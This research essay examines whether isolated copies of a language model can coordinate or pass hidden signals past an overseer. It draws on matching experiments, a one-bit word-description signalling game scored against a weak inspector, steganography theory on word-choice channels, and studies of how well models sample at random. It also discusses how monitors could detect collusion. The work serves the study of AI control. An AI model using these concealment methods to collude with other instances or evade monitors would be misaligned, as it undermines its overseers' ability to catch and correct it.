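Two copies that agree under "pick" may just be giving the same stock answer. To separate this from deliberate matching, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, added a condition in which players win only if their answers differ. They asked 12 open-ended questions, such as to name a city, a colour or a positive number, so there was no list whose order could affect the answers. In November 2025, 301 people in the United States answered under one of the three conditions, and 16 models answered each question 50 times under each condition, with no memory of earlier answers. The averages below give the chance that two answers match.

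| | No reward for matching | Reward for matching | Reward for differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 37% | 53% | 9% |

When matching was rewarded, the match rate was 41 percentage points higher for copies of a language model than for people. The gap was already 44 points when nobody had a reason to match. Trying to match added 14 points for copies and 17 for people. By this measure, the copies' advantage comes almost entirely from their tendency to give the same answers even when they aren't trying to match.

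On some questions, however, the models did match deliberately, which the averages obscure. The number 1 made up only 5.8 per cent of answers when the models could name any positive number, but 78.8 per cent when they had to match a partner. The letter E, the most common letter in English text, rose from fifth place to about half of all answers. In these cases the models switched from a habitual answer to one that a partner could work out. The match rate understates this change because the habitual answers had also matched fairly often.

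Models differed a great deal. Two copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro matched 61 per cent of the time with no reward, 85 per cent when they had to match and 12 per cent when they had to differ, so the model adjusted its answers to the task. Gemma 3 27B, a smaller Google model, matched 92 or 93 per cent of the time in all three conditions, so a test of the matching condition alone would wrongly suggest that it was very good at coordinating. Claude Sonnet 4 matched less often when it was trying to match (79 per cent) than when it was not (89 per cent). Thinking about what a partner might say can lead copies to give different answers when they would otherwise have given the same one.

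The third condition bears on whether twenty copies trying to trick an overseer would use different tricks or the same one. People who tried to give different answers succeeded 96 per cent of the time, while copies still matched in more than a quarter of cases. When Ballestero and colleagues had a model list up to 100 valid answers and then choose one at random, two copies matched only 12 per cent of the time, so the copies did have other answers available. Models that reason before answering also differed more often. But without such a method, copies are poor at varying their attempts, so an overseer who recognises one copy's trick may recognise many of the others'.

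When Ballestero and colleagues told the models that their partner was an identical copy, agreement in the matching condition rose by only 1.7 percentage points on average, which is not statistically significant. The models did mention this information in their written reasoning, and they referred more to options that stand out for everyone. But even without being told, they behaved much as if their partner thought as they did.

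### When two copies see different prompts

The players in both studies faced the same question, whereas a worker and a monitor face different ones and nobody has asked them to match answers.

Ballestero and colleagues define agreement as the probability that two instances of a model give the same answer. A model with a given prompt has some probability of giving each answer, so the chance of a match is the product of the two instances' probabilities for an answer, summed over all the answers. If the worker's context makes it choose mark A with probability 0.8 and mark B with probability 0.2, two workers match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. If the monitor's context reverses these probabilities, two monitors also match with probability 0.68, but a worker and a monitor match with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32, which is lower than the 0.5 they would get by tossing coins. Identical weights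 guarantee identical choices only if the prompts are also identical and the software adds no randomness.

The closest experimental evidence comes from a variation in which Ballestero and colleagues gave each instance a persona. They copied the age, gender, ethnicity, education and occupation of 50 of their human participants, and told each instance that it was playing for a person with one of these profiles. The models then behaved more like people, but the overall pattern stayed the same. The personas were a mild change, though, since every instance still answered the same question under the same rules. To learn how far agreement would fall between a programmer's prompt and a grader's prompt, someone would have to test exactly those prompts.

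Matching answers is also not enough for signalling. If two copies always name Paris, they agree perfectly, but neither learns anything from the other's answer. A useful mark must also be rare in honest work, which rules out anything copies write by habit, because honest instances write it too. The high agreement under "pick" is therefore of little direct use to colluders.

The number 1 comes closer to what the copies would need for a hidden signal. The models gave it about 14 times as often when they were trying to match as when they weren't (78.8 divided by 5.8), so a reader who saw it would have some reason to think the writer wanted a match. But the models that were trying to match had been explicitly told to, and an overseer with access to the same model could run the same comparison and learn to look for that number. *For Your Eyes Only* (2026) evaluates coordination between isolated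 instances and uses a language model to inspect their outputs for explicit signs of it.

Two strangers standing in for copies of a model and playing by these rules would match 31 per cent of the time on open questions, which is far too low an estimate for the copies. If the two people could agree on answers beforehand, they would match almost every time, which is too high for copies whose prompts differ. However they prepare, two people won't resemble two instances that have the same habits but read different instructions.

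### Conflicting interests and repeated play

In the matching games, players don't disagree about which match is better. Aharon and colleagues also tested the Bargaining Table, where each player prefers the match that gives them more. Two players sit at different squares of a nine-by-nine board scattered with disks of different values. Without talking, each assigns every disk to one of the two players. If they assign a disk to the same player, that player gets its value; otherwise, both lose a fifth of that value.

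The human choices came from university students in an earlier experiment. Two students together earned about 51 points over all the games. When GPT-oss-120B took one side against the students' recorded choices, the total rose to about 61. A simple program that gave every disk to the nearer player raised the total to 66 or 76, depending on which side it played. The model behaved much like that program and seldom contested a disk. This suggests that a model can coordinate despite a mild conflict over how to divide a gain. However, the partner here was a person and could not profit by betraying the model.

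Real partners may also meet more than once, and repetition can create a convention even when no option stood out at the start. The players in the Embodied Communication Game needed dozens of rounds to get from a shared preference for red to a full set of signals. Models seem able to do something similar. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (2026) cites Ashery and colleagues (2025), among others, for the finding that language models reliably converge on salient conventions in coordination games. It also points to preliminary work in which independent agents' success appears to depend on repeated interaction, material they can all see, and common knowledge, meaning that each knows what the other knows and knows that the other knows it too.

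An overseer has some control over all of these. People remember earlier rounds whether or not the experimenter wants them to, but a monitor that starts every review with an empty context cannot learn from the last exchange. A convention then can't develop from one review to the next unless the results enter later training. If the developer gives the monitor a log of past reviews, or lets it write notes for later instances, the copies can build on what happened before. A human game with twenty rounds is closer to a monitor with a log or notes than to one that starts with an empty context.

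## Isolated copies of one model passing a one-bit message

Passing a message requires more than matching answers. The sender has to write different things depending on what it wants to convey, and the receiver has to notice the difference. In *For Your Eyes Only*, Shirnin and Kudelya studied the smallest case, a one-bit message in which the sender must signal which of two equally likely words is the target. The sender and receiver are separate instances of one model. Neither sees the other's context, and they have no earlier rounds to learn from and no suggested code.

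The sender sees two words, such as "vessel" and "hotel", learns which is the target, and writes a description of each. The receiver then sees the words with their descriptions and guesses which is the target. The receiver is told that it wrote the descriptions itself, in a conversation it can't remember, and that it deliberately put something in them to indicate the target. It therefore doesn't have to work out that there is a message to find. Players of the Embodied Communication Game did have to work that out, and many pairs never managed to.

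Shirnin and Kudelya ran two main versions of the game. In the free version, the sender could write anything, and senders often just stated the answer. In the other version, the sender's instructions said that an independent model with no knowledge of the game would review the descriptions and reject any that openly gave the answer away. The reviewer was GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024.

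Each model played 300 word pairs. A third were near-synonyms such as "creator" and "maker", a third were abstract words and a third were names of concrete things. Shirnin and Kudelya expected the near-synonyms to be harder because descriptions of them would leave less room for a distinctive signal, but for most models the kind of word made little difference.

### The double-pass score

A receiver that guesses between two words will be right about half the time. A receiver with a fixed habit, such as favouring whichever description comes first, will do about as well, and could look skilled if the targets happened to come first more often. Shirnin and Kudelya therefore had each model play every pair twice, switching which word was the target but keeping the order on the page the same. A pair counts as a success only if the receiver is right both times, and the double-pass score is the percentage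 of pairs that succeed.

If the receiver is right with probability *p*₁ on the first pass and *p*₂ on the second, and the passes are independent, it gets both right with probability *p*₁ × *p*₂. Guessing gives 0.5 × 0.5, or 25 per cent. Always choosing the first description gives 1 × 0, or 0 per cent, even though half the answers are right. A receiver that is right 90 per cent of the time on each pass scores 81 per cent.

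Double-pass scores therefore look low beside ordinary accuracy figures. A score of 39 per cent corresponds to about 62 per cent accuracy on each pass, since 0.62 × 0.62 is about 0.39. This conversion is rough because some word pairs are harder than others, and a model may tend to fail both passes on the same pair.

### Results for seven models

The last column below counts a pair as a failure if the inspector flagged it, whatever the receiver answered.

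| Double-pass score | Free | Told to conceal | After filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.00% | 96.33% | 91.67% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.67% | 65.00% | 64.00% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 96.33% | 53.67% | 38.67% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 79.67% | 39.00% | 36.67% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 96.67% | 39.00% | 36.67% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 98.33% | 24.00% | 23.33% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 69.00% | 8.67% | 4.67% |
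| Guessing | 25.00% | 25.00% | 25.00% |

High scores in the free version mean little because the sender can write out the answer. More surprisingly, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the smaller of the two Qwen models, still failed on almost a third of the pairs.

The instruction to conceal lowered every score, but by very different amounts. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost less than four points to the instruction and less than five more to the inspector. gpt-oss-120b lost more than 40 points to the instruction and another 15 to the inspector, so many of its remaining successes depended on messages that even a casual reader could see. Two isolated copies with no prior agreement can therefore get one bit past a casual reader. One model did so very reliably, but most did it poorly or not at all. Even the two Gemini models ended up almost 28 points apart. One model's result is therefore a poor guide to another's, and a human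 result might be an even worse guide.

#### Scores below chance

Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored 8.67 per cent before the inspector removed anything. Shirnin and Kudelya describe this as a collapse to near chance, but it is far below chance. A player who guessed on 300 pairs would seldom score below 20 per cent, so the model cannot simply have been guessing. One possible explanation is a strong habit of picking the same position. A receiver that picked the first description nine times out of ten, whatever it contained, would score 0.9 × 0.1, or 9 per cent. Shirnin and Kudelya do not identify the cause for this model.

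Unfinished outputs also lower the scores. The sender had 2,500 tokens for everything it wrote, including its reasoning, and a trial counted as a failure if the sender ran out before completing both descriptions. When told to conceal, DeepSeek V4 Pro often ran out because it repeatedly reconsidered its plan. Gemini 3 Flash occasionally did the same.

If a sender finishes only half of its outputs but the receiver reads every finished one correctly, the score is again 0.5 × 0.5, or 25 per cent, the same as for guessing. DeepSeek V4 Pro's 24 per cent could therefore come from copies that communicate well whenever the sender finishes, or from copies that hardly communicate at all. The difference matters to an overseer because a larger allowance might make the first kind succeed. The smaller DeepSeek model outscored the larger one when told to conceal, although it did much worse in the free version,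 which suggests that the allowance was a large part of the problem.

In the filtered column, a flagged message counts as a failure even if the receiver understood it. Copies that always understood each other could therefore score zero if every message was flagged. A low score might reflect poor signalling, poor hiding or a lack of space, and each has different implications for safety.

### How much the concealment was worth

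Shirnin and Kudelya deliberately chose a weak inspector, instructing it to act as a casual observer and flag only obvious pointers to the answer. They read 100 of its decisions and found them consistent with those instructions, but they acknowledge that a reader might call some of the messages it let through open rather than hidden. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 91.67 per cent therefore measures how often its copies got a message past a casual observer.

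People overseeing a worker and a monitor would be looking for hidden signals. If they suspected this particular game, they could give the descriptions and the receiver's instructions to a third instance of Gemini 3.1 Pro. It should read the message as well as the receiver, because it would have the same weights and context, and the copies in this experiment had no secret that another copy couldn't work out. Knowing what to suspect would be harder for real overseers, because nobody would tell them that the target is one of two words.

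The overseers might also read more than the finished text. The sender had to explain its plan before writing the descriptions, but the inspector saw only the descriptions. Anyone who read the explanation would have found the scheme in plain English.

Newer models may be better at keeping such a plan out of their written reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how often models followed instructions about the form or content of their own reasoning. In reasoning traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-6 Astra complied 60.9 per cent of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1 per cent and GPT-5.5 Thinking 1.7 per cent. Anthropic ranks Mythos 5.1 among the most capable models it has tested at controlling the contents of their reasoning and at completing covert side tasks, although the company's monitoring found no instance of long-term strategic deception or evasion of oversight.

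OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide reasoning it needs in ordinary, unrelated text. In one test, the model had to solve a hard mathematics problem secretly while doing a programming job. A monitor that could see everything the model wrote always noticed. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, lists the claim that Astra is incapable of steganography among those that seem unjustified.

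Even if OpenAI is right, hiding a long calculation is much harder than hiding one bit. The calculation needs many steps that a monitor might see, whereas the sender in the word game needs only a simple plan, which a model might be able to form without writing anything down. The UK AI Security Institute, whose results OpenAI includes in the card, estimated how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without written reasoning, measured by the time a person would need. The estimate was 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. None of these tests measures one copy signalling to another, so we can't convert their results into a score for the word game.

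### Do copies do better than unrelated models?

If shared weights help, a sender's own copy should understand it better than a different model would. Shirnin and Kudelya tested this with three models and 30 of the word pairs, using the version with concealment and filtering. They still told the sender that a future instance of itself would read the descriptions. The table gives successes out of 30, with percentages in brackets.

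| Sender | Gemini 3.1 Pro receives | gpt-oss-120b receives | Qwen 3.6 Plus receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30 (100%) | 21 (70%) | 16 (53%) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 25 (83%) | 30 (100%) | 20 (67%) |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 18 (60%) | 12 (40%) | 30 (100%) |

In the table, all three models score 100 per cent with their own copies and lower with unrelated models. Shirnin and Kudelya point out that the perfect scores result from how they chose these 30 pairs, which were ones where all three models had already succeeded with their own copies. On all 300 pairs, gpt-oss-120b scored only 38.67 per cent with its own copy under the same rules.

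Suppose no model could signal and every receiver guessed. Each model would still succeed on about a quarter of the pairs. If someone kept only the pairs on which every model had succeeded with its own copy, the same-model scores would all be 100 per cent. The mixed pairings, which had no part in the selection, would still score about 25 per cent. The table would then show a large advantage for copies even though no model had communicated anything.

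The actual models did communicate, since most of the mixed scores are well above 25 per cent. The lowest is 40 per cent, and random guessing would score at least that high about one time in twenty. But the comparison between copies of one model and different models is unusable, so this experiment does not support the reported finding that models coordinate better within an architecture than across architectures, though the finding may well be true.

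Another experiment on the same 30 pairs gives further reason for doubt. Shirnin and Kudelya told the sender to lead its copy to the wrong word, while the receiver still looked for the right one. Success now meant that the receiver chose the wrong word on both passes. A sender that can point to one word should be able to point to the other, so most pairs that had worked before should have worked again. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 100 per cent with concealment and filtering, but Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 40 per cent and gpt-oss-120b 23.33 per cent, so their earlier success on these pairs was fragile. This evidence is suggestive rather than conclusive, because the instructions had also changed and a model may handle a request to mislead differently from a request to help.

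Gemini's perfect score is also useful to overseers, because a receiver that treats its copy's message as helpful can be misled by a copy with different instructions. Overseers could therefore have one instance forge a message to another, as Simmons's warden hoped to do with the prisoners' letters.

Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly read 25 of the 30 pairs that gpt-oss-120b had written for its own copy, so a model from another company could usually find the message in those descriptions once it knew to look. The selection favoured pairs with readable messages, so the rate on all 300 would probably be lower.

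### A matched human arm

No people played this game, so we can't tell whether 91.67 per cent is more than two people would manage. Shirnin and Kudelya also caution that both instances knew the rules and their roles, and that the results do not show that such signalling would happen in ordinary work, where nobody asks for it. Testing people on the same game would show how well they can stand in for copies when both have the same explicit task, but it would not remove that limit.

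The human players would have to work under the models' conditions, without agreeing on a code first or finding out whether their answers were right. Receivers should read only a few messages each, because a person who reads twenty from one sender may notice recurring patterns, while the model started every trial with an empty context. Strangers can change partners after every round, but close partners can't, so the experiment would need many couples playing a few rounds each.

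Memory also interferes with the double-pass score, because a person who has just seen "vessel" and "hotel" will remember them on the second pass. The experimenter can instead give the two passes to different players, multiply the two accuracies for each word pair, and average the products over all pairs. For the models, which gave one answer per pass, this calculation produces the ordinary double-pass score.

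People and models should face the same inspectors, including at least one that knows the game. Some senders should receive no target and just describe both words, to measure how often inspectors flag text with no hidden signal. Unfinished answers should be reported in a separate column.

#### Strangers

Suppose strangers scored 50 per cent after filtering and copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 92 per cent. A researcher who used strangers to play colluding copies of that model would underestimate the copies, at least on this task. If the strangers scored 95 per cent instead, the human game would be a conservative test in this one respect. Neither result would show whether shared weights explained the copies' score, because Gemini might just be better than most people at word puzzles.

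To separate the effect of shared weights from that of individual skill, the experimenter can give every description both to a copy of the sender and to a different model, using word pairs that nobody has selected for earlier success. Suppose copies of model A score 80 per cent, copies of model B score 60, and mixed pairs of models score 70 whichever model sends. A's copies beat the mixed pairs because A is the better player. Same-model and mixed pairs both average 70 per cent, so sharing weights added nothing. If the mixed pairs scored 50 instead, same-model pairs would average 20 points more, which individual skill could not easily explain. Thirty word pairs are too few to measure such a gain with much confidence, but several hundred would be enough.

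#### Close partners

Couples, siblings and long-standing bridge partners share habits and memories without sharing weights. Each sender's description should go to both their partner and a stranger. Both readers get the same text, so apart from chance and reading skill, any difference in their results comes from how well they know the sender. Swapping readers between pairs would even out differences in reading skill.

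If married couples scored much higher than randomly recruited strangers, that would mean common background matters a great deal even for one bit, and that strangers are poor substitutes for copies. A small difference would be harder to interpret, because a married couple still have far less in common than two instances of a model. The nearest human equivalent may be one person who writes the descriptions and reads them a month later. That person's habits would be much the same, just as the receiver has the same weights as the sender, but any memory of writing the descriptions would make the score too high.

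#### People who have studied the model

The third group would read about 50 of a model's descriptions with the targets marked, then try to identify the targets in new ones. Another group would try the same new descriptions without preparation. If studying the examples made people as good at this as the model's own copies, then outsiders could learn whatever the copies share. Trained reviewers could look for it, and researchers could train human players before a collusion game to make them better stand-ins.

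There is some reason to expect that studying examples won't let people match the copies. Shirnin and Kudelya used two words rather than three so that a sender could not just make one description stand out, since two descriptions differ from each other equally. But a receiver can also compare each description with its own idea of an ordinary one. Copies share that idea, so they may agree on which description is unusual. Shirnin and Kudelya also saw trials in which the receiver chose correctly for reasons unrelated to the sender's plan, and they suspect that it was responding to a change of style that it did not identify. A few such trials are weak evidence, because a receiver with bad reasons will still be right half the time. Testing people who have studied examples would provide better evidence. If they still did poorly after 50 examples, and then after 500, while fresh copies succeeded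 with none, the copies would probably share a sense of their own writing that people can't easily pick up by reading it.

People who have studied the model should also write descriptions for it to read. A person who plays the worker opposite a real model has to produce signals that the model recognises, and this may be a different skill from recognising the model's signals.

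## Word choice as a channel, and why people handle it badly

To recognise an unusual description, a reader needs some idea of an ordinary one, and a language model's idea consists of exact probabilities.

### How much a choice of words can carry

At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. A standard formula gives a token with score *z* a probability of e^(*z*/*T*) divided by the sum of the same expression over all tokens. *T* is the temperature, a setting chosen by whoever runs the model. Lowering it concentrates the probability on fewer tokens. Software outside the model then draws a token at random according to these probabilities.

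Suppose a model is writing a comment in a program and has got as far as "returns the". It gives "total" a probability of 1/2, "sum" 1/4, and "result" and "value" 1/8 each. Nobody would object to any of the four, so a writer with a secret could let the choice depend on it. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, founded the theory that puts a number on this. A word with probability *p* carries log₂(1/*p*) bits, which is 1 bit for "total", 2 for "sum" and 3 for each of the others. The entropy is the average:

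½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 3 + ⅛ × 3 = 1.75 bits

A choice among four equally likely words would give 2 bits. Most steps give far less, especially in programs, where the rules of the language often determine the next token. If one token has a probability of 0.99 and another has the remaining 0.01, the entropy is only 0.08 bits. Even so, an imaginary program with 900 choices like that and 100 of about 1.8 bits each would have about 250 bits of entropy, and a worker may need to send only one bit to get a monitor to approve its code.

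### What a patient reader notices

A writer can exceed the entropy by departing from normal word frequencies, but this can reveal that the text hides a message. In 1998, Christian Cachin proposed measuring this risk by relative entropy, a measure that *Computing Low-Entropy Couplings for Large-Support Distributions* (2024) restates. If *C*(*x*) is the probability of a text *x* in normal writing and *S*(*x*) is its probability in writing that carries a hidden message, the relative entropy is the sum, over all texts, of *C*(*x*) × log₂(*C*(*x*)/*S*(*x*)). The smaller it is, the less a reader can tell from the text whether it hides anything. If it is zero, the two kinds of writing have identical statistics, and the hiding is perfectly secure against someone who only reads.

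Suppose one of two synonyms appears 90 per cent of the time in normal writing and the other 10 per cent. A writer who uses them to encode equally likely yes-or-no answers will use each word half the time. A suspicious reader can treat each choice as evidence, measured in bits, with each bit doubling the odds that the writer is hiding something. The rare word is five times as likely from this writer as from a normal one, so it adds log₂(0.5/0.1), or 2.32 bits. The common word is less likely from this writer, so it subtracts 0.85 bits. Since the writer uses both equally often, the average is (2.32 − 0.85)/2, or about 0.74 bits per choice.

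Cachin's own measure averages over normal writing instead, which gives 0.53 bits here. It measures how quickly evidence accumulates that an honest writer is honest. The figure for detecting a dishonest writer is 0.74 bits.

A single choice proves very little, but *Capacity of Steganographic Channels* (2008) notes that the relative entropy over *n* independent choices is *n* times as large. A reader who starts out assuming that one writer in a thousand is signalling would typically put the odds at about even after 14 choices. After 30, the odds would be thousands to one that the writer is signalling.

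The writer can slow this down by using the rare word less often. The table shows the most information each choice could carry, the average evidence it gives the reader, and how many choices the reader needs to collect 10 bits of evidence, enough to multiply the odds by about a thousand.

| Share of rare word | Most a choice can carry | Evidence per choice | Choices needed for 10 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
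| 10% (normal) | 0.47 bits | 0 | never |
| 20% | 0.72 bits | 0.06 bits | 156 |
| 30% | 0.88 bits | 0.22 bits | 45 |
| 50% | 1.00 bit | 0.74 bits | 14 |

In the first row, the writer keeps exactly to normal frequencies and could still send almost half a bit per choice. This is the channel capacity under perfect security, the highest rate at which information can be sent reliably. *Capacity of Steganographic Channels* shows that in Cachin's setting this capacity equals the entropy of the normal source. Keeping to normal frequencies therefore cuts the rate by about half in this example, but the reader learns nothing from word frequencies, however long they watch.

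Overseers of a language model can pool word choices from thousands of instances, because all of them share the same weights. Pooling works less well for people, whose habits differ. Overseers can also run the model many times on harmless work to measure how often it normally uses each word. This baseline is useful only if the model writes honestly during the harmless work. If the model used its mark everywhere, the mark would look normal, but a monitor could no longer learn anything from it.

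### What a secure sender has to be able to do

Cachin's measure compares exact probabilities, which no real warden knows for whole documents. *Provably Secure Steganography* (Hopper, Langford and von Ahn, 2002) replaced it with a computational test. Text with a hidden message may differ from ordinary text, as long as nobody with realistic computing power can tell them apart.

In the journal version, Hopper, von Ahn and Langford describe the test as a game based on Simmons's prisoners. The warden knows the hiding method and what normal letters look like, and he picks the secret message. He lacks only the key that the prisoners share. He then receives either letters that hide the message or ordinary letters, and has to say which. His advantage is the difference between how often he answers "hidden" in the two cases, and the method is secure if that advantage is negligible.

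They also dropped the assumption that each message is drawn independently, since real messages depend on earlier ones. Their example is a computer that numbers the data packets it sends. A warden would soon notice if only the odd numbers turned up, even if each packet looked normal alone. Similarly, a programmer who has called something a "total" in one comment will probably do so in the next, so a hidden signal that switched between synonyms might stand out even if it used each word with the right overall frequency.

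Hopper and colleagues proved that secure hiding is possible if and only if one-way functions exist and the sender can sample from their own normal messages. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and cryptographers widely believe they exist.

The proof requires a private key, and two copies of a model that have never communicated don't obviously have one. Their weights are a poor substitute because the developer also has them and can run a third copy, though the developer may not know what to look for in them. Without a key, the proof doesn't guarantee that the copies' signal will stay hidden, but an inattentive overseer may still miss it.

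Sampling is harder than it looks. Anyone who can write normally already produces normal messages, but a sender has to keep word frequencies normal while choosing words to encode the secret. That requires knowing the frequencies, at least roughly, and being able to choose irregularly on purpose.

### How well people know word frequencies

Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), several of them from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tested the first of these abilities in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*. They had 60 people work through passages of web text, guessing each token and seeing the right answer before guessing the next. The players were staff or advisers of the organisation and members of a Facebook group. They earned $30 an hour and made 18,530 guesses in total.

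The players were right 29 per cent of the time on average. GPT-3, OpenAI's large model from 2020, was right 56 per cent of the time, and even GPT-Neo-125M, more than a thousand times smaller, beat every player. Practice did not help much. The seven people who made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, all scored between 26 and 32 per cent. Shlegeris and colleagues also mention an earlier experiment with a podcast transcript, in which 50 people taken together got 28 per cent right and GPT-2 got 36.

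Some of the gap comes from the test material. Tokens are often fragments of words, which people aren't used to guessing. When Shlegeris and colleagues looked only at whole-word tokens, about 62 per cent of the total, the gap narrowed considerably. Web text also contains many names and facts, and *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) cautions that the models may have done better partly because they store more general knowledge than people do. Knowing more names wouldn't help anyone decide whether "total" or "sum" is more usual in a comment.

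A second experiment came closer to testing what a hidden signaller needs, which is a sense of how likely each option is. Fifty-four people saw a passage and two possible next tokens, one real and one generated by GPT-2-small. They rated their confidence that a given token was the real one, choosing from 11 levels between 1 and 99 per cent. From 1,640 of these comparisons, Shlegeris and colleagues estimated that people's probabilities matched the text less well than GPT-2-small's. This estimate is less reliable than the first result because some players found the scoring hard to understand, and people who are bad at stating probabilities may still have a good feel for language.

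People write better than GPT-2 but are worse at predicting text. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one sensible continuation, while a predictor has to allow for all of them. A human player in a collusion game can therefore easily write an innocent-looking comment, but may have little idea whether innocent writers choose those words one time in three or one in fifty.

The largest model in these experiments, GPT-3, dates from 2020. The gap has probably grown since then, because developers first train models to predict the next token. But they then train most models further to follow instructions and reason, which moves the models' probabilities away from those of ordinary web text.

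How much the players' poor sense of word frequency matters in a game depends on the overseer. Human reviewers share it, so neither side may notice a word that turns up slightly too often. A program that counts words would catch the players. Replacing the human players with models while keeping human reviewers would therefore favour the colluders, but replacing the reviewers as well might not.

### People choosing at random

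Someone who knew the frequencies perfectly would still have to spread the rare word around naturally. Psychologists have long studied a simpler version of this task, in which people try to produce random numbers. Angelike and Musch (2024), in *A comparative evaluation of measures to assess randomness in human-generated sequences*, describe a basic consensus that people fall into predictable patterns.

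In *Analysing Humanly Generated Random Number Sequences* (2012), Schulz, Schmalbach and colleagues asked 20 students in Kiel for two series of 300 digits from 1 to 9, at one digit a second, with a seven-minute break in between. The students were told to imagine drawing numbered table tennis balls from a box and putting each one back. A program used the patterns in one series to predict the other. Given the previous seven digits, it predicted the next one correctly 27 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for guessing. For the most predictable student, it was right 46 per cent of the time.

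Most people share many of these patterns. They avoid giving the same digit twice in a row, for example, although *An architecturally constrained model of random number generation* points out that with ten options about a tenth of the answers should be repeats. *An improved modeling approach to investigate biases in human random number generation* adds that people often reuse particular pairs of numbers. Other patterns vary from person to person. When the Kiel program had two series by one student and one by another, it picked out the odd one in up to 88 per cent of cases, where guessing would give 50. The test covered only 20 students and a gap of a few minutes, so we can't tell how long these personal patterns last.

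In *A Re-Examination of “Bias” in Human Randomness Perception*, Warren, Gostoli and colleagues (2017) dispute that these habits are simply errors. They suggest that the habits may reflect how random events really appear to someone who can attend to and remember only a few at a time. This makes little difference to an overseer, because the habits are equally predictable either way.

A human colluder who tried to use a rare word "now and then" would probably space it too evenly. The experimenter could remove this handicap by giving the players dice and a table of word frequencies. If the players then did much better, their earlier failures would reflect human weaknesses more than the strength of the oversight.

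### Models have the probabilities but can't easily steer by them

Tests of whether language models can choose at random on request suggest that they are not ideal at this, even though they compute exact probabilities at every step. *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025) found that models can describe a fair coin but struggle to simulate one.

Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, repeatedly asked several of Google's Gemini models and Alibaba's Qwen models, in separate sessions, to pick a digit from 0 to 9 with equal probability. The models described the task correctly in their written reasoning but still chose some digits, such as 7, more often than others. Larger models were not meaningfully better, and changing the temperature did not fix the problem.

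Gu and colleagues read the probabilities directly from models that had to answer without reasoning first. Qwen3-8B put about 97 per cent of its probability on two digits. Its base version, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions and reason, gave every digit between 5 and 14 per cent. The entropy was about 3.3 bits for the base version, close to the maximum for ten digits, and only 1.1 bits for the finished model. For this one choice, later training removed two-thirds of the capacity for a hidden message and made the digit easier for both an overseer and another copy to guess.

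In another test, the models played a guard who inspects one of four servers on each request. They were told to choose all four equally often, so that an attacker could not exploit a pattern. A guard who managed this would let 75 per cent of attacks through, the best possible result. Over 1,024 separate requests, Gemini 3 Flash inspected one server so rarely that an attacker who noticed would succeed 96.6 per cent of the time. For Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the figure was 99.9 per cent.

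In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) tested 11 models on 15 probability distributions, with 1,000 samples for each. When a model produced all the samples in one long reply, the median model passed a statistical test on 7 per cent of the distributions, and the best model passed on 40 per cent. When every sample came from a separate session, ten of the 11 models failed on every distribution and the other passed on one.

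One of the basic distributions in that set was a coin that lands on one side 70 per cent of the time. In separate sessions, eight of the 11 models missed the target by between 27 and 32 percentage points, about the error a model would make by always giving the likelier answer. Using a rare word one time in ten is a similar task.

Ordinary writing doesn't depend on this skill, because the software's random draw keeps words at their usual frequencies. To send a message, however, a model has to choose a particular word itself, by making its probability close to 1. It then has to keep the overall frequencies normal across thousands of sessions, even though no session has access to the choices made in the others. Zhao and colleagues' models performed worst when they had no earlier samples to refer to. Copies that used the same mark many times would therefore probably shift word frequencies enough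 for a patient overseer to measure. Measuring frequencies protects much less well against a mark that copies need to use only once.

This weakness is not safe to rely on. Gu and colleagues found that capable models can convert a random number they are given into a sample from another distribution, so they mainly lack a source of randomness. A model that can run programs can generate random numbers with a single line of code. Overseers could search the records for calls to random number generators, but many legitimate programs make them too. Zhao and colleagues also say that their results do not rule out better sampling by future models.

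People and copies of a language model are both bad at choosing at random. Each student in Kiel had a partly personal pattern, but all copies of a model favour the same words when given the same prompt.

### Using a code that someone else supplies

Hiding a message in a paragraph is a very different task from choosing digits. Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested this task directly in *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, using three of the smaller current models. They gave each model an everyday request, such as one for advice, along with a short secret message and an explicit rule for hiding it in the answer. Another session of the same model then tried to recover the message from the answer and the rule. Each model wrote 2,400 answers.

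| Model | Messages recovered | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1,270 | 53% |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 1,411 | 59% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 2,140 | 89% |

Only 14 of the recovered messages appeared openly in the answer. But the researchers wrote the rule the models used, so these figures measure whether a model can follow a code, while copies in a real collusion would have to find one. Shirnin and Kudelya's word game required finding a code, but only for a single bit. The recovery rates also do not measure how well an alert overseer would detect the messages, because a hidden message can still make the text look odd.

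In 168 cases the sender encoded the message correctly but the receiver missed it. A low score on a test like this, or on a human game built the same way, might therefore mean that only one of the two players needs to improve.

The models also filled gaps in the rules without being asked. Some rules specified how to transform the message but not exactly where in the text to put the result. Tailor and colleagues found 706 answers, 675 of them by Gemini, in which they could reconstruct the message from a pattern that the instructions never mentioned. They gave all three models one group of 158 such answers, 153 of them by Gemini. Gemini recovered 157 of the messages, GPT-5.4-mini recovered 19, and Claude-Haiku-4.5 recovered one.

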